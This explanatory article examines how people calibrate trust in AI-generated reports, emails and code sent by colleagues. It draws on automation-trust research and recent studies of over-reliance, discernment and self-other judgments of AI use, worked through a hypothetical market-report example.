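# Calibrating trust in AI-generated work produced by someone else

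## What does it mean to trust another person's AI-generated work the right amount?

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in something matches how trustworthy it is. Engineers and psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly by watching people run machines such as autopilots and automatic pumps. Generative AI, software that writes text, code and analysis on request, has brought the same problem into office work, where the person who has to judge the output is often not the one who used the software. Colleagues send each other reports, emails and code made with AI, and the recipients have to decide whether to use the work, check it or set it aside.

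Suppose a colleague (the sender) uses AI to draft a ten-page market report on whether their company should start selling in a new country, and sends it to the person who has to recommend yes or no by Friday (the recipient). The recipient has no time to redo the research. The report reads well and contains an estimate of the market's size, a table of competitors, a sales forecast and a list of references. The sender may have checked every figure against its source or only skimmed the draft, and the report could look much the same either way.

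Many people receive AI-generated work from others. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which 38% of US desk workers reported receiving "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to check, repair or redo it. Those workers estimated that dealing with it took 3.4 hours a month. The researchers note that earlier studies have mostly looked at the person using the tool, while the tool's role often stays hidden from the recipient. They interviewed 22 knowledge workers at Microsoft and surveyed 1,534, and found that the workers held their colleagues to obligations in how they prepare, share and take responsibility for AI-supported work.

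### The tool, the sender and the document

A person who receives an AI-generated market research report may trust the tool, the sender or the document. Trusting the tool means believing that the AI model does accurate market research. Trusting the sender means relying on the person who chose the questions, read the draft and thought it good enough to pass on. Trusting the document means having read it and found it sound. A strong model can still produce a bad report when the sender asks it the wrong question, and a careful sender can turn a poor draft into a sound one. The recipient's decision depends only on the document, so their opinion of the tool and the sender matters as evidence about the document, most of all when they can't judge it directly.

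In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks in many steps) and half an hour to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The instructions said that the data had no record of who had left. An agent that got the whole task in one prompt would construct the missing record from the same variables it then used to predict it. The resulting model scored about 90% accuracy or higher, but the score didn't measure how well it could predict real departures. Eleven of the 20 participants handed in work with this flaw. A manager who received one of those files would have seen a complete analysis with an excellent result. The researchers chose the task because the agent reliably got it wrong, so the study doesn't estimate how often AI-assisted analysis goes wrong. But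 it suggests that readers can learn little about the quality of an analysis from how finished it looks.

Recipients also judge the sender and the tool by different standards. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people play students who got a course schedule from an adviser. In some versions an AI assistant caught the adviser's mistakes, and every student ended up with a valid schedule. Participants rated the adviser, the assistant and the pair separately. Advisers who had made a mistake lost trust, and the assistant gained none for catching it. The study simulated a single low-stakes meeting, and participants gave ratings and stated intentions but never had to act on a document. Still, it suggests that people mostly blame the person who hands over the work, even when software visibly shaped the result.

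An error in the document doesn't always lower the recipient's trust in its source, either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which participants were harder to persuade of false claims than of true ones. But when nobody told them the right answers, those whose assistant made false claims still trusted it as much as others trusted a helpful one. One explanation is that they were confident enough to keep their own view but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Similarly, the recipient of the market report could correct a competitor's price they happen to know on page three, then accept the sales forecast on page eight without knowing whether it's right.

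Readers' beliefs about whether AI was used can also affect how they judge a document, even when those beliefs are wrong. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 readers with machine-learning expertise to rate research abstracts written by a person, written by an AI model, or edited by the model. The readers were confident that they could tell which was which but could not do so reliably, and their guesses still affected their ratings of clarity and credibility.

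### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard definitions come from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and could harm them. Reliance is a behaviour, which for the market report means acting on it without redoing or checking it. Trustworthiness is a property of the tool, the sender or the document, and describes how well it would actually serve the recipient.

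Trust makes people more likely to rely on something, but Lee and See list other influences on reliance, such as workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own ability. A recipient with an hour before a meeting may use a report they distrust, and one who trusts the sender completely may still check the market size because the company is about to spend a lot of money based on it.

The difference between stated trust and actual reliance matters for reading the evidence, because asking people about their trust is much easier than observing what they do. In the study by Ma and colleagues, participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and more satisfied, but raters did not score their work any higher. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed during the task. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate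 Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively, and argue that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI advice when they should. So a survey in which workers express distrust of their colleagues' AI-generated reports does not show whether they use those reports anyway.

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and what the trusted thing can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. In a 1997 paper on automation, Parasuraman and Riley called the matching failures of behaviour misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance, using automation or its output when one shouldn't. Disuse is under-reliance, rejecting or neglecting automation that would have helped. The recipient misuses the market report by recommending a launch based on an invented market size. Throwing away a sound report because AI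 drafted it, then paying an analyst to produce the same answer two weeks later, is disuse. Most of what researchers know about when people misuse or disuse automation comes from operators working with machines.

Lee and See also require resolution, which is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. Someone may have the right amount of trust on average and still trust good and bad work equally. Lee and See also distinguish trust in a whole system from trust in its parts. For the report, that would mean trusting the competitor table, which the recipient can compare with public price lists, more than the forecast.

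When the recipient can't check much, the judgment falls back on the sender. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, proposed that people judge someone's trustworthiness on three grounds:

- **Ability** is skill in a particular domain. People may trust a gifted technical analyst with the numbers and still not want that person to phone an important customer. Knowing the market and knowing where AI models make mistakes are different abilities, and a sender can have one without the other.
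- **Benevolence** is the wish to do the other person good, apart from any selfish motive. A benevolent sender spends an hour checking figures so that the recipient doesn't have to.
- **Integrity** is keeping to principles that the other person finds acceptable, including matching words with deeds. If the sender writes "I checked the numbers", integrity is what makes that sentence worth anything.

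A lack of ability, benevolence or integrity can undermine trust. For example, an able and honest mentor with no attachment to an employee may be the wrong person to confess mistakes to, while a kind mentor who doesn't understand the company could damage the employee's career. Mayer and colleagues, who give this example, expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, before people have had much chance to see benevolence. Trust in a report from a stranger in another department would then depend heavily on whether the stranger seems honest about how they made it.

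Mayer and colleagues' model of trust fits the AI tool less well, because they defined trust for someone who appears to act with a will of their own. Lee and See translate the model's three grounds for trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why its designers built it), and they warn that a machine has no intentions of its own. They also describe *meta trust*, the trust that another person's trust in the automation is appropriate, which fits the recipient's situation almost exactly. Lee and See had in mind teams sharing control of a machine, and noted that nobody had yet studied the question. The recipient of the market report faces it in another form, because they didn't see the AI model at work and much depends on whether the sender trusted it the right amount.

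### Why less trust is not better calibration

Making recipients more suspicious of AI-generated reports can lead them to reject more sound reports as well as more flawed ones. Suppose a recipient gets 100 AI-generated reports over a year, of which 80 are sound, meaning good enough for the decision at hand, and 20 are flawed. The recipient accepts 60 of the sound reports and 10 of the flawed ones. The company then circulates a warning that AI makes mistakes. Over the next 100 reports, with the same mix, the recipient accepts 48 sound ones and 7 flawed ones.

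| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reports accepted, of 80 | 60 (75%) | 48 (60%) |
| Flawed reports accepted, of 20 | 10 (50%) | 7 (35%) |
| Under-reliance (sound reports rejected) | 25% | 40% |
| Over-reliance (flawed reports accepted) | 50% | 35% |
| Discernment | 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 | 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 |
| Wrong decisions, of 100 | 30 | 39 |

Discernment is the acceptance rate for sound work minus the acceptance rate for flawed work. The warning lowered both rates equally, so the recipient became stricter but no better at telling good reports from bad. They rejected three more flawed reports, but also twelve more sound ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a flawed report does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, which may be true for a decision about entering a new country.

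Discernment doesn't capture everything. A recipient who accepts all 100 reports has zero discernment (1.00 − 1.00) but makes only 20 wrong decisions, fewer than the recipient in the table. Raees and Papangelis similarly point out that people who follow every recommendation of an accurate system perform well but are merely complying. Accepting everything works only while most of the work is sound. At the acceptance rates in the left-hand column, the more selective recipient makes fewer wrong decisions once more than a third of the reports are flawed. Someone who knows that 80% of reports are sound and accepts 80% of them at random has the right amount of trust on average but no discernment.

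Calibrated reliance means relying on work when it is sound and not when it is flawed. Measuring it requires knowing which reports are flawed. Researchers can know this by planting errors, but people in an office usually find out late or never.

The measure comes from research on false news, where scepticism is also confused with good judgment. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 articles with 194,438 participants, and defined discernment as the average accuracy rating of true news minus that of false news. People were good at telling the two apart, and when they erred, they tended to doubt true stories more than they believed false ones. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more to gain from getting people to accept true news than from getting them to reject false news. This may not hold for AI-generated reports, because false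 news tends to be sensational, which helps people spot it, while a wrong market estimate is no more sensational than a right one.

The warning in the example also has real counterparts. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong fact-checks, tips for spotting false stories or news coverage of misinformation. In the United States and Poland, these lowered belief in both false and true claims. The effects in Hong Kong were mostly too small to detect. In the United States, where the researchers followed up, the effects had vanished after a week.

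Warnings about AI may do even less. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of people using AI systems that sometimes state falsehoods and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. One intervention made people more sceptical of AI without significantly reducing the influence of specific false claims. Blanchard and colleagues explain how this can happen by distinguishing between scepticism, checking and reliance. A recipient can doubt the market report without checking whether its market size is right, check it and miss the error, or find nothing conclusive and use it anyway.

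More information doesn't necessarily help either. Among the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Two questions remain. Why might people trust a colleague's AI-generated work too much or too little? And what could the sender attach to help the recipient tell a sound report from a flawed one?

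## When do people rely too much or too little on machines?

For decades, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have seen operators rely on machines too much and too little. Parasuraman and Riley define *use* as a person's choice to switch automation on or off. That choice can go wrong as *misuse*, relying on automation too much, or *disuse*, relying on it too little. They also describe *abuse*, which can happen before the operator makes any choice, when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the effects on the people who work with the machine.

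### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Operators who misuse automation stop monitoring it properly or let it bias their decisions. How well they monitor depends on their workload, how reliable and consistent the machine is, and how clearly it displays its state. In 1995 the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned. Lee and See recount that the crew didn't intervene and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

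Disuse often starts with false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley explain that designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering the base rate, meaning how often the dangerous condition occurs. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults and goes off wrongly in 1% of normal checks. If one check in a thousand involves a real fault, then 10,000 checks contain 10 faults, and the alarm sounds for nearly all of them. It also sounds about 100 times when there is no fault. Only about one alarm in eleven is real, so operators will become slow to respond.

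Operators can also reject a machine because it takes away evidence they used to have. Shoshana Zuboff, who studied computerised workplaces in the 1980s, found that some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers, which reduced the benefits to the mills. One operator Zuboff quotes used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and felt uncomfortable "being away from these sights and smells".

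Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse encourages both misuse and disuse, because it leaves the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Similarly, if a company tells its staff to draft reports with AI but gives them no time to check the drafts, the checking may fall to whoever receives the report, even if that person doesn't know the subject.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

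John Lee and Neville Moray (1992, 1994) used a simulated pasteurisation plant to study when operators hand a job to a machine and when they take it back. Operators could run each of the plant's two pumps and its heater by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. In the first study, operators did ten training trials and then fifty more over three days. On trials 26 and 40, a pump stopped responding accurately. After every trial, the operators rated how much they trusted the automation.

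A fault lowered trust over several trials, and trust came back gradually too. Lee and See summarise the pattern with a first-order differential equation, in which trust moves towards a new level at a speed proportional to the distance still to go. If trust starts at T₀ and the machine's new behaviour would eventually bring it to a level L, then after t trials

T(t) = L + (T₀ − L) · e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the time constant, a measure of how slowly trust adjusts. Take an operator whose trust is 8 out of 10 when a fault sets in that would eventually bring it down to 4. With a time constant of five trials, trust is still about 5.5 five trials later. The numbers are invented, but they show why a single experience with a machine may leave trust a long way from where it should be.

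Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports this experiment and three more with the same plant. Operators also rated their confidence in running the plant by hand. They generally left a controller on when they trusted it more than themselves, and took over when they didn't. A statistical model built from trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the three controllers. The model also worked in another experiment with different faults, where the individual biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation.

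An operator can judge a machine correctly and still rely on it too much or too little because they misjudge their own ability. Lee and See describe an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) in which the automation copied each participant's behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. The participants still had more confidence in themselves than in the automation. In another study, a vehicle navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust in it more in a city they knew than in one they didn't.

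When people rely too little on a machine, the two together can perform worse than the machine would alone. Wiczorek and Meyer describe this problem with alarm systems in *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation*. Operators often rely on an alarm so little that the pair's sensitivity, its ability to separate real signals from noise, falls below that of the alarm. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that operators may be overconfident in their own abilities, trust the alarm too little, or both.

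Small differences in initial trust can also grow, because operators mostly learn what a controller can do by relying on it. Someone who trusts it slightly more than they trust themselves switches it on, sees it work and trusts it more, while someone who trusts it slightly less keeps to manual control and learns nothing new about it. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust didn't fully recover after the machine improved, and why some people end up using automation all the time and others never.

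### After a visible error

People can come to distrust a reliable machine after seeing it make mistakes. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) showed university students slides of terrain and asked them to decide, with help from an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

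By contrast, students who learned why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when this wasn't justified. The explanation seems to have had the opposite effect from the company-wide warning about AI, making people more willing to accept the aid's answers but not necessarily better at picking out the right ones. Explaining why a tool makes mistakes can reassure people without showing them whether a particular answer is wrong.

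An error's predictability can matter as much as its size. In several studies that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant one. People also kept using faulty automation when they knew about the fault in advance. For example, if a pump always delivers 10% too little, the operator can compensate by setting it higher.

### Human or machine, expert or novice

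The research so far concerns trust in a machine, but the recipient of the market report deals with both a machine and a colleague. Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann studied whether people treat the same advice differently depending on who or what they think it comes from. *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization* (Madhavan, 2005) describes the experiment, in which participants screened airline luggage with the help of an adviser. The adviser was either a person or an automated aid, either a novice or an expert, and either high or low in accuracy.

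Participants relied more on a "novice" machine than on a "novice" person. But when "expert" machines made errors, participants' reliance on them dropped significantly compared with their reliance on "expert" people. In ratings given afterwards, participants still trusted machines more than people at every level of expertise. The trust ratings did not show the drop in reliance on expert machines, which is one more reason to distinguish attitudes from behaviour.

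In contrast, a later experiment, *Who's the real expert here?*, found that participants were biased towards the human adviser, and that the bias reversed only when the machine's credentials were far better. Participants had to choose a route for a military convoy through an area with roadside bombs and insurgents, and the descriptions of the advisers followed the earlier work by Madhavan and Wiegmann. The task may explain part of the difference, since looking for objects in luggage images seems more like a machine's job than judging what insurgents might do. A market report contains both sorts of work. The competitor table mostly involves finding and copying information, while the sales forecast involves judging how customers will behave.

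People also seem to trust machines and human partners in similar ways. In *The dynamics of trust* (2000), Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan had participants run a simulated plant in which they could delegate control of a pump. Some delegated to an automatic controller, while others delegated to what they thought was another operator but was actually the same controller. In both groups, trust fell quickly when performance declined and predicted delegation, though it predicted delegation less strongly when participants thought their partner was human.

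Lee and See report one possible explanation. Operators may feel that they share responsibility when they work with another person, but that the final responsibility is theirs when they work with a machine. If recipients of AI-generated reports feel the same way, a colleague's name on the cover could make them less careful.

### Complacency

In this research, complacency means monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. Lee and See describe a series of experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues in which participants who monitored a highly reliable automated system while doing other tasks often missed its failures. In a separate study, people whose only task was monitoring detected almost all failures.

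The researchers repeated the work with experienced pilots and with rare faults, in case inexperience or unrealistically frequent faults had caused the result, and found the same thing. Having participants do the monitoring by hand for ten minutes in the middle of a session made them substantially better at catching failures afterwards.

A trusting disposition doesn't seem to cause overreliance. In one experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire meant to measure complacency caught 53.4% of the machine's failures, compared with 18.7% among low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. Monitoring less can also be reasonable, since failures are rare and an operator who checked a dependable gauge every ten seconds would neglect other tasks.

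Both people in the market-report example could become complacent. After twenty good drafts from the AI model, the sender may skim the twenty-first. After ten good reports from the sender, the recipient may skim the next one, assuming the sender checked it. The recipient's complacency is riskier because an operator who relaxes can still look at the gauges, but the recipient can't see that the sender has stopped checking.

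### How the recipient differs from the operator

The operators in these experiments had several advantages over someone who opens a colleague's report.

| | Operator of a machine | Recipient of the market report |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Dozens or hundreds of trials with the same machine | One document, perhaps with a few earlier ones from the same sender |
| Feedback | Often soon after each trial | Months later or never |
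| View of the work | Can watch the machine run and read its instruments | Sees only the finished document |
| Knowledge of the machine | Knows which controller is on and what it does | May not know the tool, the prompt or which parts AI wrote |
| Alternative | Switch to manual control | Redo the research or decide without it |

Experience alone doesn't guarantee calibrated trust. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had participants identify the dominant colour in a display with help from automation whose reliability changed over time. When reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, trust kept falling throughout, even after the automation had become perfect, according to one of the researchers in *Most people don't trust automation*. One theory is that participants learned early on that their own judgment was better and stopped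 considering the automation's advice. Readers may likewise keep distrusting a colleague whose first AI-generated reports were poor, even after the colleague's work has improved.

Operators who doubt a machine can also watch it more closely. In Lee's fourth experiment with the plant, operators more often monitored the automation they distrusted. An operator who distrusts a pump can glance at a display and learn about it with little effort. To check the market report as closely, its recipient would have to open every reference and rebuild the forecast. With a decision due on Friday, a recipient who distrusts the report may discard it or use it anyway, and learn nothing about its quality in either case.

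A report is easier to inspect than an automatic pump because the recipient can read all of it before relying on it. Lee and See point out that operators can't observe a controller that carries out actions unless they rely on it, but they can observe automation that only supplies information. But reading a report doesn't by itself show whether its claims are true.

These differences affect performance, process and purpose, which Lee and See describe as the three grounds for trust in automation. People also infer one ground from another, so someone who sees steady results may infer that the method is sound, and someone who knows the method can guess what results to expect. Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several of these grounds and can be fragile when it rests on only one.

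#### Performance

The recipient lacks most of the information about performance, because they rarely learn how earlier work turned out. The sender's earlier reports help only if the sender made them in the same way. Five good reports written by hand are little evidence about a sixth drafted by an AI model, and the recipient may not know that the method changed.

The recipient also has trouble telling whether the sender or the AI made a mistake. In the plant experiments, a fault in one controller didn't lower trust in similar controllers that operated independently, so operators could keep using the ones without faults. If the sender typed the competitor table by hand and AI wrote the rest of the report, a wrong price in the table is little reason to doubt the forecast, but it is a stronger reason if AI produced everything. A recipient who doesn't know who produced each part can't tell how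 much of the report to doubt.

People who have no experience with a machine often rely on other people's experience with it. Lee and See mention a study in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated how common false alarms were cancelled the effect. What the recipient has heard about AI tools in general could similarly affect how they judge the market report, even if it isn't true of the tool the sender used.

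#### Process

The recipient has almost no information about how the report was made. The sender knows which tool they used, what they asked for, how many drafts they threw away and which figures they checked, but the report doesn't have to include any of this.

The way people work with AI affects the quality of what they hand over. In the study by Ma and colleagues, professionals with more data-science expertise tended to break the problem into parts and question what the agent produced. Novices more often copied and pasted and left important decisions to the agent. Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to hand in invalid work. The study was too small to establish this pattern.

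The sender may also learn where a tool usually fails. After a year of using one, they might know that it copies tables accurately but invents references, and check accordingly. Its errors are then partly predictable to them, like those of the pump that always delivers too little. The same errors surprise the recipient, and surprising errors damage trust most. This could make recipients more suspicious of a tool than the sender is, even if both have seen the same number of mistakes.

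#### Purpose

The recipient still has some information about purpose, but most of it concerns the sender. With an industrial controller, people can ask whether the operator is using it for the job its designers intended. General-purpose AI models are hard to judge this way because companies offer them for almost any task that involves text. A recipient who knows that the sender used one still doesn't know whether it is good at estimating the size of a foreign market.

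The recipient may know a good deal about the sender's purpose, though, such as whether this colleague wants the launch to succeed, is usually careful with other people's time or is trying to finish their work before a holiday. Purpose can also be the first thing people rely on. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for trusted its purpose before they had seen much of its performance. Members of temporary teams do something similar when they have to trust each other without any shared history.

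The results of Kim and colleagues fit this account. Their participants blamed the adviser even when an AI assistant caught the mistakes, and they were less willing to go back to an adviser who had made one. The researchers had expected visible checking by the AI to soften the loss of trust. The loss was smallest when the AI monitored the adviser automatically, but the differences between the versions weren't statistically significant.

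Judging AI-generated work by its sender is reasonable when the recipient has little else to go on, but the sender's goodwill is weak evidence that a number is correct. A colleague who wants a product launch to succeed and wants to save the recipient trouble can still have believed a market size that the AI model made up.

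## Do people judge others' AI use more harshly than their own?

The recipient of the market report can't watch the sender work, so judging the report partly means guessing how the sender used AI. People seem to guess less generously about others than about themselves. This self–other gap is the difference between how people judge their own AI use and the same use by someone else. It is one half of a common claim that people distrust other people's AI output while relying on their own. The other half concerns what people do with answers they prompted themselves. Researchers have mostly studied the two halves separately, with different participants and tasks.

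### Who did the work

Begum Celiktutan, Anne Kathrin Klesse and Mirjam Tuk report nine studies with 4,498 participants in *Acceptability lies in the eye of the beholder* (2024). The tasks included job applications, student assignments and brainstorming. According to RSM (2024), the Rotterdam business school where they did the research, half the participants wrote something with ChatGPT or imagined doing so. The other half thought about someone else producing the same thing, potentially with ChatGPT's help. Everyone then estimated what percentage of the result came from ChatGPT.

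Participants gave themselves about 54% of the credit and ChatGPT 46%, but they gave other people about 38% and ChatGPT 62%. The researchers attribute the difference to participants' belief that they mostly used ChatGPT for inspiration, while others used it to outsource the work. Participants also found their own use of ChatGPT more acceptable than other people's.

These averages can't both be accurate. Everyone who rated their own work is "someone else" to the other participants, so the two averages would match if people judged correctly. Tuk thinks users overestimate their own contribution because they believe they used ChatGPT only for inspiration. The researchers also checked the estimates with a ChatGPT detector, but a detector can only estimate how much of the wording came from a machine. If the sender of the market report chose the competitors and worked out the assumptions behind the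 forecast, then let ChatGPT write the sentences, the detector's result would greatly understate their contribution.

People's prompts suggest that they use AI tools for both inspiration and outsourcing. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants could use an AI model for simple tasks. Many pasted the task straight into the prompt, while others used the model to recall the name of an Olympic medallist they had in mind, or wrote their own summary of a story and asked for input on it. A recipient who suspects outsourcing will therefore sometimes be right, but how much of the work a person did doesn't show whether the result is sound.

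### How often and how well others use AI

People may also think that others use AI more than they do themselves. *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations* (Purcell, Dong and colleagues, 2023) studied tools that alter or generate messages between people, such as software that rewrites a text or changes someone's face on a video call. In the first study, 477 people in the UK rated how likely they and others were to use each of six such tools, from 1 to 5. They rated others at 3.73 and themselves at 2.80.

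In the second study, 765 people in the US rated either their own use or other people's, so nobody compared the two directly. The gap remained, as participants rated others' likelihood of using the tools at 71 out of 100 and their own at 40. But they found other people's use slightly more acceptable than their own, at 57.6 against 52.9, the reverse of what Celiktutan and colleagues found.

The tools may explain the difference. Someone may not want software to alter their own face or voice but have no objection when other people use it. The studies are also dated. Setionago (2026) points out in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* that Purcell and colleagues collected their data in 2021 and 2022, before many current tools became widely used, and didn't say whether "others" meant friends, colleagues or strangers.

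Purcell and colleagues also measured how closely people's expectations about the use of AI tools followed their views of what is acceptable. When people found a tool 10 points more acceptable, they expected to use it about 7.8 points more themselves, but expected others to use it only about 3.4 points more. The researchers conclude that people expect others to use these tools irresponsibly, with less regard for what is acceptable. But the difference could also arise because people know their own preferences and have to guess those of strangers. Their guesses about strangers would then follow their own standards less closely even if they thought well of strangers.

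More recent research suggests that people underestimate how much others use AI. In a survey reported in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), participants estimated on average that 42.4% of Americans use chatbots to write or edit messages, which the researchers consider too low. Participants thought that people close to them, including close colleagues, were substantially less likely than the general public to use chatbots this way. *The efficiency-gain illusion* also found that people underestimate the rate of AI use.

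The finding about close colleagues matters most at work. Someone who gets the market report from a colleague they know well may never suspect that AI wrote any of it. They would then read it like any other report, and judge it more harshly only if they found out.

People also think they are better at using AI than others. *I see a double-edged sword* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,004 people in the US, who tended to believe that they would benefit more from ChatGPT than others would and could use it more critically, ethically and efficiently. This gap in perceived skill depended on how much people thought they knew about ChatGPT, but not on how much they actually knew. Someone who is better at using AI than a colleague could reasonably check the colleague's AI drafts more closely than their own, but the survey suggests that people's belief in their greater skill is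 poor evidence that they have it.

### The same email from oneself or from a boss

Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman came closer to the recipient's situation by asking 1,158 full-time professionals in the US about an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals (Dolan, 2025, *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*). Each participant saw one of eight versions. The email was presented as either the participant's own or their supervisor's, and AI's part in it ranged from light editing to writing most of it from a short prompt.

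Coman told Carrier Management that participants rated their own use of AI about the same however much it had helped. They were much less lenient with their supervisors. When the supervisor had used only a little AI, 83% considered them sincere, compared with 40% to 52% when AI had done most of the writing. The share who agreed that the supervisor was the email's author fell from 93% to 25% when AI had done most of the writing and the prompt wasn't visible.

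But most participants said they were comfortable with a supervisor using AI for such emails. Although they thought less of a supervisor who used it heavily, they did not find the emails less effective, and sometimes found them slightly more so. Similarly, the recipient of the market report could be annoyed with the sender and still present the forecast to the board.

The comparison has a weakness, because the supervisor also outranks the participant. People may expect more personal effort from a boss than from a peer, and Dolan notes that the results might differ between peers. The kind of message also matters, because a congratulatory email is valuable mostly as a sign that the sender cares, while the market report is valuable if its figures are right.

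A smaller experiment, *The New Social Image* (2026), varied how competent and how proactive a worker's AI assistant was, and had participants take either their own point of view or a peer's. Participants saw the worker as less accountable for the work when the AI was more competent, and the drop was larger from the peer's point of view. If this holds in offices, a more competent AI may reduce the sender's credit more in colleagues' eyes than in the sender's own.

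People seem to expect others to judge their AI use harshly, and they act to avoid it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 remote workers in the US to categorize images with the help of AI recommendations. Workers could win a contract extension if an evaluator gave them good feedback. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less often and performed worse, even though they knew the evaluator had instructions to judge their expected accuracy on the same AI-assisted task. They feared that relying heavily on AI would make them seem to lack confidence in their own judgment.

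Almog measured how people behaved when they used AI themselves. The studies that compare judgments of oneself and others measured something other than behavior.

| Study | Own use compared with that of | What participants judged | Harsher on others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celiktutan and colleagues | Someone else | Credit for the work, acceptability | Yes |
| Purcell and colleagues | "Others" in general | Likelihood of use, acceptability | Expected more use, but found it slightly more acceptable |
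| Chung and colleagues | Others in general | Benefit, skill | Yes |
| Cardon and Coman | Their supervisor | Authorship, sincerity, effectiveness | Yes about the sender, when AI did much of the writing |
| *The New Social Image* | A peer | Accountability | Yes, when the AI was competent |

None of these participants had to decide whether to act on a piece of work. Their answers show that people tend to be harder on others when assigning credit or judging sincerity, but not whether they would also rely less on others' work.

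### How much people check their own AI output

Many people accept answers from AI tools they consult themselves, even when the answers are wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. Participants accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI model's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or deliberation.

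The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another 2026 experiment, in which researchers deliberately gave people a model that was usually wrong on the questions, so that relying on it couldn't be defended as sensible delegation. Without AI, people admitted they didn't know the answer 44% of the time and were right 27% of the time. With it, those figures fell to 3% and 9%. Some people who would have answered correctly on their own asked the AI and got the question wrong. Offering money raised the figures only to 8% and 16%.

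These experiments show over-reliance, because the answers people accepted were wrong. But accepting 80% of wrong answers doesn't show how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who also accepts 95% of right answers has a discernment of 0.15, while someone who accepts 80% of both has none. The puzzles also have a single correct answer that a person can often work out in a minute, unlike a market forecast.

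People seem to check little even when the AI isn't unusually bad. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. Often they copied the question in and accepted the answer. Similarly, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who took the AI's advice gave more detailed answers but failed to check the output thoroughly. Seeing the advice, which was randomly assigned, made people more confident in both the AI and themselves.

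Writing with AI may work differently. *Authorship Drift* (2026) reports that people's trust in the AI model rose as they wrote with it, while their confidence in their own ability fell. It suggests that trust grows because a revision has no single correct answer and is hard to evaluate, so people give too much weight to how competent the model seems. Operators in Lee's plant experiments generally left a controller on when they trusted it more than themselves. If writers behave the same way, they would hand over more of the work as they go.

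A Microsoft Research survey published in 2025 found a similar link between confidence and checking among 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used AI. According to a summary by Atlassian, a software company, the people who put the least effort into checking had the most confidence in the AI, and those who put in the most had the most confidence in their own judgment. This doesn't show that confidence causes people to check less, since someone might reasonably be more confident in the AI and check less on an easy task, where the AI is likely to be right and there is little to check.

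Requiring people to approve AI output doesn't guarantee that they check it either. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people, mostly students and researchers, spend about 15 minutes with a tool that drafts literature reviews and stops at certain points until the user approves its work. Afterwards, 35% of participants reported high trust in its summaries without additional human checking. Participants who reported this trust tended to expect larger time savings, which makes sense because checking takes some of the time the tool saves. However, the researchers only asked for ratings and didn't record how carefully anyone read the summaries.

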